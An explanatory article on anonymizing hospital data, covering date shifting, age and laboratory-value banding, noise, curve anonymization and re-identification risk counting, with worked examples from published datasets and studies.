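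The US Census Bureau's experience with survey data, rather than patient data, shows the harm secrecy can do. The bureau alters some ages in the samples of individual records it publishes for researchers. *Age Adjustments in the 2006 ACS Single-Year Public Use Microdata Sample*, a bureau notice, describes the technique as randomly adjusting the reported ages of a subset of people. Alexander, Davern and Stevenson (2010), in *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files*, compared such samples with the bureau's published tables, which draw on much fuller data.

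For the 2000 census, the counts from the sample and the table agreed to within 1.5 per cent at every age up to 64. At 65, the sample implied 895,052 women, 17 per cent fewer than the 1,079,328 in the table. The errors also affected other statistics. Too many women in their seventies appeared to be working, probably because the bureau had given some younger people higher ages. Alexander and colleagues blame a misapplied privacy procedure. The bureau would not explain the mistake in detail, saying that this might weaken the privacy protection.

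The bureau released corrected ages in December 2009 and December 2010, according to *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files*, a notice from IPUMS, a project that distributes census data. Almost every age from 65 upwards changed. When the bureau altered ages in its labour force survey from January 2011, it warned in *Revisions to CPS DataFerrett and FTP Files* that most estimates would no longer exactly match the published figures.

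Alexander and colleagues could find the mistake only because correct tables existed, and users of hospital data seldom have such tables. A hospital that shifts ages can help them by publishing the true number of patients in each broad age group, together with the range and distribution of the random shifts.

### Why shifting all dates leaves age unchanged

Many hospitals already shift dates, but ordinary date shifting leaves age unchanged because it preserves every interval, including the one between birth and a visit. The table gives the invented patient from the first section a date of birth and shifts her dates by 41 days. The last column adds a second offset of −600 days to the birth date alone.

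| | Hospital's record | One offset for all dates | Second offset for birth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of birth | 12 March 1952 | 22 April 1952 | 31 August 1950 |
| Operation | 5 June 2023 | 16 July 2023 | 16 July 2023 |
| Days between them | 26,017 | 26,017 | 26,617 |
| Age at operation | 71 | 71 | 72 |

If the same offset shifts a patient's birth date and operation date, she is still 26,017 days old at her operation. Anyone who knows both real dates can calculate that number and search for it. It is far more distinctive than an age of 71, which covers 365 or 366 possible ages in days. Replacing the birth date with an age in whole years removes this detail. If users need a birth date, only a second offset changes the age it implies.

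Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same offset also preserves the ages of children, whose exact ages matter more. *PIC, a paediatric-specific intensive care database* describes records in which each child's dates of birth and death were shifted 50 to 100 years into the future by a single offset. The calendar dates are fictitious, but a baby who died at nine days old still has that age at death in the file.

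### The Norwegian cervical screening test

An early large test of random shifts used 5,693,582 records from 911,510 women in Norway's cervical screening programme. The records contained dates of birth, screening and death, test results, laboratories and any later cancer diagnoses. Sen (2021), one of the researchers, describes the procedure in the lecture *Anonymization and re-identification risk analysis at the Cancer Registry of Norway*. The team first changed the day in every date to the 15th of the month, then moved the dates by a random number of months between −4 and +4, excluding zero so that nobody kept her true months. Sen explains that the team kept the shift below six months because an infection with HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, takes about that long to clear.

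*The Fuzzy Factor*, an article by the study's publisher, AACR, gives the results for an attacker who knows that a woman is in the data.

| Version of the data | Average risk | Unique records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic dates | 97.1% | over 94% |
| Every date set to the 15th | 9.7% | 6% |
| Months shifted as well | 9.8% | 6% |

Nearly all of the measured gain came from setting the dates to the 15th, which is a form of banding. The random shift added nothing to it because the researchers measured risk with ARX, a program that counts how many released records share the same values. Moving records to other months doesn't make them more alike, so the count hardly changes. The count also doesn't reflect the attacker's main difficulty, which is that the months in the file are no longer the true ones. Giske Ursin, the registry's director and the study's senior author, made this point when she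 said that the shift makes it harder to link the records to other datasets.

The intervals between each woman's dates stayed the same, including the one between birth and screening, so the test does not show what happens when a hospital alters ages. Medical Xpress' *Two methods to de-identify large patient datasets* (2017) reported that Ursin also cautioned that the approach was specific to this dataset. Sen reported that the registry was using some form of blurring in all its databases by 2021.

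### Three ways of shifting dates in Paris

Cohen and colleagues did test a separate shift of the birth date. They used the records of 1,938,898 patients of the Greater Paris University Hospitals, a group of 38 public hospitals, who had 3,950,145 stays between August 2017 and April 2024. They compared three schemes:

- **Base:** one random offset moves all of a patient's dates, including the date of birth.
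- **Birth:** the same, with a second random offset for the date of birth.
- **Hospital stay:** the birth date, the date of death and each stay get offsets of their own. Admission and discharge move together, so the length of each stay is unchanged.

Every number of days within the chosen limit was equally likely, and the limits ranged from 7 to 1,000 days in either direction. The imagined attacker had access to the data and knew a patient's sex, date of birth, hospitals, dates of admission and discharge, and date of death if there was one. The researchers called a record unique if no other record could match those facts under any possible shift. Unlike the Norwegian count, this measure accounts for the uncertainty that shifting creates.

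With no alteration, the attacker could single out 94 per cent of patients. The base scheme reduced uniqueness only slightly, even with shifts of up to 1,000 days, because the attacker could still use the exact age at admission, the lengths of stay and the gaps between stays. The other two schemes reduced uniqueness two- to four-fold, depending on the size of the shift, which leaves between about a quarter and a half of patients unique. Cohen and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, since a real attacker might also know diagnoses or blood results. Restricting which patients a user receives lowered the average risk more than shifting did.

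Increasing only one of the birth scheme's two offsets reduced uniqueness roughly with the logarithm of the shift, so going from 100 to 1,000 days helped about as much as going from 10 to 100. Moderate shifts of similar size to both the birth date and the hospital dates worked better than a very large shift to one of them.

### What the shifts did to the Paris results

The researchers repeated six typical studies on the altered data to measure the damage. The average age at admission across the whole cohort barely changed, although many individual ages did, as one would expect when the random shifts are centred on zero. A shift of up to 1,000 days has a standard deviation of about 577 days, but the shifts nearly cancel in an average over 1.9 million patients, leaving an expected error of less than half a day. The researchers warn that results for small subgroups can be distorted more.

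In the bronchiolitis cohort, however, shifts of 1,000 days under the birth and hospital stay schemes strongly affected the age results. Bronchiolitis is a lung infection that mainly affects babies. For example, if a hospital moves a six-month-old's birth date by up to 1,000 days either way, there is a 41 per cent chance that the new date falls after the baby's admission, which makes the age negative. If the hospital then changes each negative age to zero, the errors no longer cancel, and the average released age of six-month-olds becomes about eleven and a half months.

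All three schemes also flattened the winter peaks of bronchiolitis and influenza once shifts exceeded 7 days, because the shifts spread each week's admissions over the surrounding weeks. Shifts of 7 days or less left the weekly pattern almost intact. Cohen and colleagues suggest that hospitals could instead move dates by whole years plus a few days, which would preserve the season, but they caution that this might flatten or duplicate epidemics that differ from year to year.

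With shifts of up to 100 days, the base and birth schemes gave survival curves for pancreatic cancer patients very close to the original. Estimates from a Cox model, which measures how factors such as age and treatment change the risk of dying over time, also stayed within about 1 per cent of the original. Larger shifts distorted the estimates markedly, partly because a shift can push a diagnosis or death outside the dates that a study covers, even when it leaves the intervals between events intact. The good result at 100 days is only mildly reassuring about altered ages, because 100 days is a small change in an adult's age, and a hospital that shifts ages by two or three years can't rely on it.

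The hospital stay scheme did worse because it changed the time between diagnosis and death. It can also reverse the order of events. If two stays begin 30 days apart and each moves independently by up to 100 days, there is a 36 per cent chance that the later one appears first. Cohen and colleagues advise against this scheme for any study that follows patients over time.

The sixth study grouped 1,998 cancer patients by their dates of birth and sequences of hospital stays. It used a clustering algorithm, which sorts patients into groups that aren't defined in advance. The table gives each group's size and median age, from youngest to oldest.

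| Scheme, with shifts up to 1,000 days | Youngest | Second | Third | Oldest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 511 (60.4) | 562 (68.6) | 498 (76.7) | 427 (86.1) |
| Base | 511 (60.4) | 562 (68.6) | 498 (76.7) | 427 (86.1) |
| Birth | 783 (61.4) | 588 (72.5) | 409 (82.8) | 218 (90.0) |
| Hospital stay | 799 (61.2) | 448 (71.7) | 360 (78.9) | 391 (86.2) |

The base scheme changed nothing. The birth scheme shrank the oldest group by almost half and raised its median age by four years, but left the intervals between stays unchanged. The hospital stay scheme also changed the intervals, raising the median from between 55 and 80 days, depending on the group, to between 237 and 392 days. A researcher looking for typical patterns of cancer care would have described patterns that the real patients did not follow.

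Patients aged 90 and over had the highest uniqueness, typically 29 per cent above the average for all patients, and the least reliable results of any age group. Children under 15 were 54 per cent less unique than average. The researchers attribute the difference to the oldest patients' more distinctive paths through the hospitals. Merging everyone over 89 therefore solves only part of the problem, because it makes their ages identical but doesn't change the details of their stays.

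### How published datasets treat age

Four recent clinical datasets show how much practice varies.

| Dataset | Age as released | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-IV, Boston | exact age in one reference year; over 89 shown as 91 | one offset per patient |
| HiRID-II, Bern | five-year bands; 90 and over merged | random offset that keeps season, weekday and time of day |
| MIMIC-BR, Brazil | age, with 89 and over merged | one offset per patient |
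| Hospital infections, Chongqing | exact age | year and month only |

None of the four teams added a random number to ages. MIMIC-IV gives exact ages but shifts dates to between 2100 and 2200, and users can see only the three-year period that contains a patient's real reference year. An attacker who knows a patient's age and year of admission therefore has to search at least three years of admissions. Researchers must also apply for access to the data.

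*Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)*, by Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues (2026), describes records of 30,599 adults from three consecutive years, which it does not name. The team went further with fields other than age. They merged any length of stay shared by fewer than 20 patients into a broader category and changed the discharge dates to match, so a user who calculates how long these patients stayed gets the category rather than the true interval. The hospital reviews each proposed study before granting access.

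The Chongqing dataset has the fewest restrictions, as anyone can download it. In *From Raw Hospital Records to an AI-Ready Surveillance Dataset*, Han, Shu and colleagues (2026) released data on 1,240 episodes of hospital-acquired infection and gave three reasons for keeping exact ages. Age is an important risk factor, and banding it would lose too much information. The combination of age, sex, ward and month of admission does not single anyone out in this dataset. Chinese law, as they read it, also permits releasing ages without unique identifiers.

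The first reason is plausible, but Han and colleagues did not train a model on banded ages to measure the loss. The second does not follow from their check, which tested k-anonymity with ages grouped by decade although the published file contains exact ages. They reported that the smallest group had seven episodes, which is hard to believe. If every group has at least seven, the 1,240 episodes form at most 177 groups, or between four and five a month. Each group would need at least seven infections among patients of the same sex and age decade, admitted in the same month and infected in the same ward, but the hospital has 38 wards and about 32 such infections a month. Even if the figure is correct, seven patients in the same decade can have seven different ages, which would make each of them unique in the published file.

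## Replacing laboratory values and vital signs with ranges

A hospital can blur measurements in the same two ways as ages, by replacing them with ranges or adding random numbers, but the right amount of blurring depends on the measurement. Five-year bands suit almost every adult, whereas a range of five units is narrow for a platelet count of 250 and too wide to be useful for a creatinine of 0.8. Most results are also nearly normal, and the few extreme ones are both medically important and easy to recognise.

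### Where to cut

The table shows how four methods would release three creatinine results, in mg/dL, from an invented hospital. Healthy kidneys clear creatinine from the blood, so a high value suggests kidney trouble. The 1.37 result is from the woman in the first section, and the 8.60 result is from a patient on dialysis.

| Method | 0.80 | 1.37 | 8.60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounding to one decimal | 0.8 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
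| Equal widths of 0.5 | 0.50–0.99 | 1.00–1.49 | 8.50–8.99 |
| Equal shares (fifths) | 0.74–0.86 | 1.07 or more | 1.07 or more |
| Clinical limits | below 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 5.0 or more |

Rounding is the simplest method. Lulamba and colleagues describe a birth weight recorded to four decimal places, which could identify a child when combined with the date and place of birth. They suggest one decimal place, which turns 3.4127 kg into 3.4 and leaves about twenty common values. But doctors define low birth weight as under 2.5 kg, so a baby of 2.46 kg rounded up to 2.5 would no longer count as low. A hospital can avoid this by cutting off the extra digits, so 2.46 becomes 2.4. Rounding does little to protect the dialysis patient, who may still be the only one with a value of 8.6.

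Ranges of equal width are easy to understand, and the largest possible error is the same for every patient. In the invented hospital, however, the range 0.50–0.99 contains about two-thirds of all results, while 8.50–8.99 may contain only one. The hospital would therefore need an open range at the top, such as "5.0 or more", like top-coding for age.

When every range holds the same number of results, nobody stands out on a single test, but the ranges become very wide where results are sparse. With the fifths in the table, a slightly raised creatinine falls in the same range as one that requires dialysis.

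Clinical limits follow the way doctors use a test. The limits in the table come from the original SOFA score, which rates organ failure in intensive care. Lulamba and colleagues recommend clinically or biologically valid ranges and say that two tests used in HIV care, the CD4 cell count and the viral load, are easy to group this way. A model trained on such ranges can't learn from differences within the normal range. The limits may also depend on the patient. A haemoglobin of 12.5 g/dL is normal for a woman but low for a man, so the label "low" can cover different values for different patients.

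A hospital can combine these methods by setting some range boundaries at clinical limits, dividing the crowded ranges between them into equal shares, and merging any range that has too few patients into a neighboring one.

The data holder must also decide whether to release the range itself or a single number in its place. The median is a better choice than the midpoint when results cluster near one end of the range. If most creatinines between 1.60 and 3.90 are close to 2, the midpoint of 2.75 makes these patients look sicker than they are. Any single number also removes the variation within the range. *Quantifying the Impact of Anonymization-Induced Clinical Data Quality Loss* describes how replacing lengths of hospital stay with a group average removes variation, which can interfere with statistical models fitted afterwards.

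Ranges also hide variation that journal editors may need to check. Sachinidis and colleagues explain that editors may become suspicious when a study's variances differ unexpectedly from those in comparable experiments, because this can be a sign of invented data. An editor who receives only ranges can't compare the variances properly.

### How INSPIRE rounds its values

INSPIRE uses equal shares, with special treatment for the extremes. Lim and colleagues prepared each laboratory test and vital sign as follows:

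1. They removed laboratory results with remarks such as "clotted" or "diluted".
2. If a patient had several values within five minutes, they kept the median.
3. They found the percentiles of each variable. The 10th percentile, for instance, is the value that 10 per cent of results fall below.
4. They replaced every value between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with the nearest of 19 percentile points: the 5th, 10th, 15th and so on up to the 95th. A value between the 2.5th and 7.5th percentiles became the 5th.
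5. They raised lower values to the 2.5th percentile and reduced higher ones to the 97.5th.

This leaves at most 21 levels. Each of the 19 middle levels covers about 5 per cent of the results, and each end level covers 2.5 per cent. The next table shows 10 of the 21 levels for creatinine in the invented hospital.

| Position among all results | Measured value | Released value |
| --- | --- | --- |
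| Below the 2.5th percentile | below 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2.5th to 7.5th | 0.44–0.51 | 0.49 |
| 7.5th to 12.5th | 0.52–0.56 | 0.55 |
| 42.5th to 47.5th | 0.76–0.78 | 0.77 |
| 47.5th to 52.5th | 0.79–0.81 | 0.80 |
| 52.5th to 57.5th | 0.82–0.84 | 0.83 |
| 82.5th to 87.5th | 1.12–1.23 | 1.17 |
| 87.5th to 92.5th | 1.24–1.59 | 1.35 |
| 92.5th to 97.5th | 1.60–3.90 | 2.10 |
| Above the 97.5th percentile | above 3.90 | 3.90 |

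The woman's creatinine barely changes, from 1.37 to 1.35. The dialysis patient's drops from 8.60 to 3.90, which hides how unusual it was but also removes more than half of it. The rule picks the percentile nearest in rank, which may not be the nearest in value. For example, a creatinine of 3.80 becomes 2.10, although 3.90 is much closer.

The released data are therefore most exact for healthy patients. Near the middle, neighbouring levels are 0.03 apart, a difference no doctor would act on, while the top three levels are 1.35, 2.10 and 3.90. For tests where low values are dangerous, the same loss of detail occurs at the bottom of the range. If the 2.5th percentile of oxygen saturation is 92 per cent, a patient with an emergency reading of 70 per cent also appears as 92.

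Some tests have so few common values that the rule barely changes most results. If sodium follows a bell curve around 140 mmol/L, with the NIH study's standard deviation of 3.5, the 21 percentile points round to about 13 of the 15 whole numbers from 133 to 147. Nearly every ordinary sodium result would stay the same or change by 1 mmol/L, while a life-threatening 118 would become 133.

The five-minute median can also erase an event before the values are rounded. The monitors at the Seoul hospital recorded vital signs every minute during operations. If a patient's mean blood pressure is 82, 48, 50, 80 and 81 mmHg in five successive minutes, the median is 80, which doesn't show the two-minute drop.

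Rounding prevented Lim and colleagues from matching INSPIRE's laboratory values with those in VitalDB, the earlier dataset that shares some of its operations. But someone else could round VitalDB's values in the same way, because the 21 levels are visible in INSPIRE. The rounding also leaves the times of the tests almost intact. For operations in both datasets, 97.9 per cent of VitalDB's laboratory measurements had a counterpart in INSPIRE within five minutes. Someone who knows exactly when a patient's blood samples were taken could search for the same intervals between tests without using the results.

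### Random noise and the Vanderbilt experiment

A hospital can also add a random number to each result instead of grouping results into ranges. This avoids artificial jumps between ranges and keeps extreme values close to the originals, which helps researchers who study very sick patients but also makes those patients easier to find. In the invented hospital, shifting creatinine by up to 0.2 in either direction hides a patient with 0.80 among more than half of all results. The same shift leaves the dialysis patient's value between 8.40 and 8.80, where it may still be the only one.

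Lulamba and colleagues suggest that adding a random whole number from 0 to 250 might suit HIV viral loads, which laboratories report in copies per millilitre of blood. For a patient with 40,000 copies, this changes the result by less than 1 per cent and hides little. For a patient with 20 copies, there is a 28 per cent chance that the released value reaches 200, the limit US treatment guidelines use to judge whether the drugs are working. Adding only positive numbers also raises the average by 125. Noise proportional to the result and centred on zero would avoid both problems. Lulamba and colleagues also mention choosing the noise separately for patients with outlying values, as long as those values stay informative.

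The hospital must then choose between using one random shift per patient for each test and drawing a new shift for every result. A single shift preserves changes over time exactly, but anyone who knows one true result can calculate the shift and recover the patient's other results for that test. New shifts prevent this but, as with ages, they average out when a patient's true value is stable.

Noise can also change how a doctor would interpret a result. If the upper limit for potassium is 5.0 mmol/L and the hospital adds random noise between −0.3 and +0.3 in steps of 0.1, two of the seven possible draws turn a normal 4.9 into a high result. No draw can push a potassium of 4.2 over the limit, so this error affects only patients whose results are near it.

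*Reducing patient re-identification risk for laboratory results within research datasets* (Atreya, Smith and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a more careful method could avoid this. The study used 8.5 million laboratory results from 61,280 patients at Vanderbilt University, or about 139 per patient. The records already met HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard. The study assumed an attacker who had five to seven of a patient's results and used them to search for that patient's record.

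The researchers first examined how distinctive the unaltered results were. They then altered the results in two ways, either by adding simple random offsets or by following rules derived from clinical experts and meant to keep the medical meaning of each result. Because altered results seldom match the originals exactly, the simulated attacker ranked the candidate records instead of looking for an exact match.

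Simple noise changed the clinical meaning of up to 26 per cent of the results, compared with up to 4 per cent for the expert method. Re-identification rates differed only slightly between the two. A hospital that wants to add noise therefore has good reason to ask clinicians where it would do harm. The similar re-identification rates don't show that either method protected patients well.

Blurring individual results gives little protection against an attacker who knows five of them. Suppose that each blurred result still rules out 95 per cent of patients, that the results are unrelated, and that each of the 61,280 patients has one panel. On average, about 0.02 other patients (61,280 ÷ 20⁵) would then match all five results by chance. Each of INSPIRE's levels also holds about 5 per cent of results, so a full blood count could remain distinctive there too. As with the NIH panels, some results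 are related, so more patients would match than this calculation suggests.

Preserving "clinical meaning" is also a narrower standard than preserving accuracy. A method can keep every normal result within the normal range and still distort the differences among those results, which a model might have used.

### Trends that vanish or jump

Doctors often learn more from a change than from a single value. For example, by a common definition, a patient has acute kidney injury if creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within two days, or to at least 1.5 times its earlier level within a week. The next table applies INSPIRE's rule, with the invented percentiles, to three patients tested three days in a row.

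| Patient | Measured creatinine | Released creatinine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.25, 1.41, 1.58 | 1.35, 1.35, 1.35 |
| B | 1.58, 1.62, 1.59 | 1.35, 2.10, 1.35 |
| C | 8.60, 5.20, 4.10 | 3.90, 3.90, 3.90 |

Patient A has a kidney injury that doesn't appear in the released data. Patient B is stable but appears to have an injury and a full recovery, because a change of 0.04 crossed the edge of a range. Patient C's creatinine fell by half, but the released data show no change. Any method with fixed ranges has this problem, and narrower ranges only replace a few large jumps with more small ones.

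The hospital could calculate the change from the exact values and release it as an extra field, but this would reveal some of what the ranges hide. All three of patient A's values lie between 1.24 and 1.59. If the file also shows a rise of at least 0.3 from the first day to the third, the first value must be between 1.24 and 1.29 and the third between 1.54 and 1.59.

### Ratios and differences

Many studies combine several measurements into one quantity, and the uncertainties add up. *Association between the preoperative serum albumin-to-creatinine ratio (sACR) and in-hospital mortality*, a 2026 study of INSPIRE patients with chronic kidney disease, divides one rounded value by another. The woman from the first section has an albumin of 3.1 and a creatinine of 1.37, so her ratio is 2.26. From her released ranges of 3.0–3.4 and 1.20–1.39, a user can tell only that the ratio lies between 2.16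 and 2.83.

Capping extreme values does more damage, particularly for kidney patients, who are the most likely to have very high creatinine. With an albumin of 3.0, the dialysis patient's true albumin-to-creatinine ratio is 0.35, but it rises to about 0.77 after INSPIRE's rule reduces the creatinine from 8.60 to 3.90. All patients above the highest level get the same creatinine, so their ratios differ only because of albumin.

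Subtraction is even riskier when the two values are close together. *Higher intraoperative arterial-to-end-tidal carbon dioxide gradients are associated with postoperative respiratory morbidity* uses INSPIRE to study the gap between carbon dioxide in the blood and in exhaled air, which widens when parts of the lung receive air but little blood. Suppose a released blood value of 40 mmHg stands for 39–41 and an exhaled value of 35 stands for 34–36. The apparent gap of 5 could be anything from 3 to 7. The rounding error is at most 2.5 per cent of the blood value but up to 40 per cent of the apparent gap. According to the study, two values with the same time in INSPIRE may also come from different moments, because the dataset's times are accurate only to five minutes.

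If a hospital knows which ratios and differences researchers need, it can calculate them from the exact values and release the results as ranges. But the extra fields reveal more about each patient, and researchers will still want quantities that nobody anticipated.

### Units, laboratories and other hospitals

Ranges also make it harder to combine data from hospitals that use different units. American and Korean hospitals usually report creatinine in mg/dL, and many European ones use µmol/L. Exact values in mg/dL can be converted by multiplying by 88.4, but a converted range may not line up with the ranges another hospital uses. For example, a released range of 1.20–1.39 mg/dL is about 106–123 µmol/L. If another hospital uses ranges of 100–119 and 120–139 µmol/L, the first range overlaps both, and it is impossible to tell which one a patient belongs in.

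A hospital that has changed units over the years should convert all results to the same units before it calculates percentiles, or the cut points will be meaningless. A change of laboratory method is harder to handle. Older chemical methods for creatinine tend to give higher results than newer enzymatic ones, so the same blood sample can fall into different ranges depending on the method. INSPIRE covers ten years and records all times relative to a patient's first admission for surgery. If a test changed during that decade, users couldn't tell which results came before the change, so they couldn't correct for it.

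Percentile points also depend on which patients are in the dataset. Half of INSPIRE's operations were on people aged 60 or over. *Healthcare-Based Multimodal Recovery Prediction for the Warfighter*, from August 2026, uses this dataset to develop a model of recovery for soldiers, who are mostly much younger and fitter. Soldiers' results would fall mostly into some of the levels based on the Seoul patients and leave others nearly empty. A muscular soldier may also have raised creatinine with healthy kidneys, because muscle produces creatinine, whereas the same value in a 70-year-old is more likely to indicate disease.

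*Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model for Postoperative In-Hospital Mortality Risk* (November 2026) pools 99,735 operations from INSPIRE with 74,255 from West China Hospital. If each hospital calculates its own percentiles, the 90th percentile stands for different values at different hospitals. If only one hospital rounds its data, a model could identify that hospital from the 21 repeated values and learn its death rate instead of anything about the patients. Applying one published set of cut points to every hospital's data is safest. A hospital that releases rounded values should therefore publish its cut points as well as the levels, since users can't work out the cut points exactly from the levels alone.

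### Protecting a whole curve

Monitors in operating theatres and intensive care record single numbers and continuous curves such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), which traces the heart's electrical activity. *VitalDB, a high-fidelity multi-parameter vital signs database in surgical patients* describes the release of such curves from 6,388 operations, with times given in seconds from the start of each recording. These relative times remove the calendar date but keep the shape of the curve.

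The shape of an ECG trace can identify someone. Hammer and Strufe (2025), in *Challenges of identification and anonymity in time-continuous data from medical environments*, note that researchers have used ECGs to verify people's identity, much like fingerprints. A pacemaker also leaves visible spikes in the trace. An attacker might even use the intervals between heartbeats to link two recordings of the same patient, although Hammer and Strufe say this still needs testing.

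The methods for single results work badly on curves. Putting each point into a range turns a smooth line into steps. Adding separate noise to each point makes the line jagged, and because neighbouring points are closely related, an attacker can use them to estimate and remove some of the noise. Doctors look for differences as small as 0.1 millivolts when they diagnose a heart attack from an ECG, so Hammer and Strufe say the noise should stay well below that. Adding noise to the times can put the points in the wrong order.

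Hammer, Buglowski and Stollenwerk (2024), in *Semi-local Time sensitive Anonymization of Clinical Data*, warn that an attacker may already have a person's ECG from a wearable device. They propose hiding each curve among similar ones. Their program can first cut the recordings into shorter segments. It then measures the similarity of the curves in each segment by their Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let a dog walk the whole of one curve while its owner walks the other, with neither turning back. The program forms groups of at least k similar curves and releases only each group's highest and lowest values at each moment.

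If three patients have airway pressures of 18, 20 and 23 at one moment, the band runs from 18 to 23. Because the edges are real measurements, the method needs groups of at least three. With two patients, the edges would reveal both curves, and an attacker would only have to work out which curve belonged to which patient. In a larger group, the patients who form the edges can change from moment to moment, which makes any one patient hard to trace.

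Hammer and colleagues tested the method on airway flow, airway pressure and oxygen saturation from animal experiments, with 12 or 28 curves in each set. They measured the loss as the width of the band divided by the full range of the data, so 0 means no loss and 1 means nothing useful remains. With groups of at least three, the median loss was 0.15 to 0.42 for whole curves and 0.27 to 0.34 for segments. Larger collections should contain more closely matching curves and allow narrower bands, but these tests were too small to show by how much.

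Each band also represents several patients. A researcher can use it to study the typical shape of a breath, but can't connect one patient's curve with that patient's later death or recovery, and a prediction model needs that link. When the program cuts the recordings into segments, a patient may be in a different group in each segment, so nobody can follow one band from start to finish. The method also doesn't protect patients if a hospital releases the same data again with different groups, because comparing the versions may expose individual values.

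Hammer and Strufe later criticised this method, among others, for offering no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and concluded that no existing technique was suitable for medical curves. They favour a form of differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much the released data can reveal about any one person. The noise at each point would have to account for the points before and after it. They set out the requirements for such a method but did not build one.

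A hospital that needs to release data now can replace the curve with a few summaries chosen for the study, such as the lowest blood pressure during an operation and the number of minutes it stayed below 65 mmHg. If the hospital calculates these from the original curve and puts only the results into ranges, the summaries would still reflect the two-minute drop that INSPIRE's median removed.

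## Checking the altered data and deciding who may use it

After altering ages and measurements, a hospital must measure the risk again on the file it plans to release. The analyst does the count as before, but also applies the alterations to the attacker's facts. An insurer that has a creatinine of 1.37 and can see the levels in the released file will search for 1.35.

### What INSPIRE's figures leave out

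Lim and colleagues calculated INSPIRE's k of 129 from age band and sex alone. They left out height, weight, diagnoses and operations because outsiders in South Korea can't easily obtain them at scale. That reasoning applies to an attacker who wants to identify thousands of patients, but not to a former husband or an employer, who needs these facts about only one patient. Lim and colleagues also left out the measurements and the unaltered intervals between events.

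Adding a single fact can greatly lower k. INSPIRE's 15 age bands and two sexes make 30 groups, and 1,581 operations ended in death in hospital. An even spread would be about 53 deaths per group, but few young patients die after surgery. When Lim and colleagues added death to age and sex, they could say only that k stayed above 2.

They also report a risk below 0.002 per cent for every type of attacker in ARX, the program the Norwegian team used. This is hard to reconcile with a k of 129, because a patient in a group of 129 has a risk of one in 129, or 0.78 per cent. Even the average risk is about 0.02 per cent (30 groups divided by 131,109 operations), ten times the reported limit. ARX may have calculated something else, such as a risk relative to the whole population, but the paper doesn't explain the figure.

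The paper also does not specify whether k counts operations or people. Analysts should count people, because some of INSPIRE's roughly 100,000 patients had several operations, and 129 records could therefore belong to noticeably fewer than 129 people.

k does not reflect some of the team's precautions. They excluded 16,176 patients who had opted out of data sharing. They searched Google News for reports of operations at the hospital, found 2,332 articles and removed three patients. They also deleted diagnoses of officially rare diseases and records of drugs that fewer than 100 patients had received. These steps protect the patients whom a stranger could most easily recognise, but do little to stop someone who has a copy of a patient's ordinary blood panel from identifying that patient.

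### Counting combinations of blood results

Seven blood tests with 21 levels each allow 21⁷ (about 1.8 billion) combinations, or roughly 13,700 for every operation in INSPIRE. If patients were spread evenly across these combinations, almost nobody would share one.

Real patients have far fewer combinations of levels than are possible, because many results rise and fall together. Haemoglobin and haematocrit allow 441 pairs of levels, but a patient with low haemoglobin nearly always has a low haematocrit too. If the two levels never differed by more than one step, only 61 pairs would occur, and each would contain about seven times as many patients on average as if patients were spread across all 441.

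Suppose the other five tests are red cells, white cells, platelets, creatinine and urea. If a known haemoglobin leaves three plausible levels of haematocrit and five of red cells, and a known creatinine leaves nine of urea, the total drops to 21⁴ × 3 × 5 × 9, or about 26 million. These limits are invented, and real ones are less clear-cut. A test with few common values, such as sodium, reduces the total further. The 1.8 billion is therefore an upper limit on how varied the results can be, and doesn't show how many patients have a unique combination.

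Correlation between laboratory values also protects some patients much better than others. Most patients share their pair of haemoglobin and haematocrit values with many others. Someone with severe iron deficiency may have a haemoglobin at the 10th percentile and a haematocrit near the middle, and could be the only patient in the file with that pair.

No formula gives the number of such patients, so the hospital has to count them:

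1. Choose the facts that one kind of attacker would hold, such as age, sex and a full blood count from one day.
2. Take those facts from each patient's original record and apply the same bands and ranges as in the release.
3. Count the people in the released file who match.
4. Report the share of patients with only one match, as well as the average risk.
5. Repeat the count for attackers who know more or less.

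If the hospital has shifted values randomly, step 3 must include every person whose original values could have been shifted to the released ones, as Cohen and colleagues did in Paris.

Patients with many tests need particular attention. If 10 per cent of panels are unique and a patient has 20 unrelated panels, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them is unique. An attacker would need a copy of that panel to identify her, but with a longer record, more people could have a copy of a unique panel.

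Lim and colleagues did not publish such a count, but anyone with access to INSPIRE could make one from the rounded results in the released file.

### Deleting records or restricting users in Paris

A hospital can try to remove the remaining risk by deleting every patient who resembles too few others. In Bern, this removed almost 8 per cent of admissions when the team compared patients by age, height, weight and sex. In Paris, the simulated attacker also knew the hospitals and dates of each stay, and reaching a k of 5 meant deleting more than 99 per cent of records before any dates were shifted. After shifting, the median loss was still 88 per cent. The loss varied with the patient group and the method, and the middle half of the results fell between 69 and 90 per cent.

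Cohen and colleagues concluded that the data left after the deletion were unsuitable for meaningful epidemiology. The remaining patients are also unlikely to be typical, because a patient with one short stay at a busy hospital has more patients with similar records, and so is more likely to be kept, than one with ten admissions.

Minimisation worked much better, but only against one of their two attackers. The table gives the median share of attacks that succeeded.

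| Records the attacker can open | Doesn't know whether the patient is included | Knows the patient is included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All patients | 86% | 86% |
| Patients with one disease | 0.8% | 100% |

The researchers calculated an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chance that the patient is in the file by the share of records that are unique. Their smallest cohort had 3,580 of the 1,938,898 patients, so a randomly chosen patient had a 0.18 per cent chance of being in it. An attack on that patient could succeed no more often than that, even if every record were unique.

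An attacker who knows that the patient is included doesn't face this obstacle. A smaller file even helps this attacker, because it contains fewer people who could be mistaken for the patient.

Which column applies depends on the disease and on who is trying to identify the patient. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might choose a target who is already in the cohort. A researcher with access to pancreatic cancer records may know that a coworker had the disease and was treated at one of the 38 hospitals. The coworker's risk is then close to the figure in the right-hand column.

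### Notes that give the exact values

A hospital may release a woman's age as 70–74 alongside a discharge letter that begins "71-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.37". Software that removes only the identifiers on the Safe Harbor list will leave both numbers in the letter. Lim and colleagues avoided this problem by releasing no notes. They turned written entries about life-support machines into yes-or-no fields and replaced the names of operations with codes.

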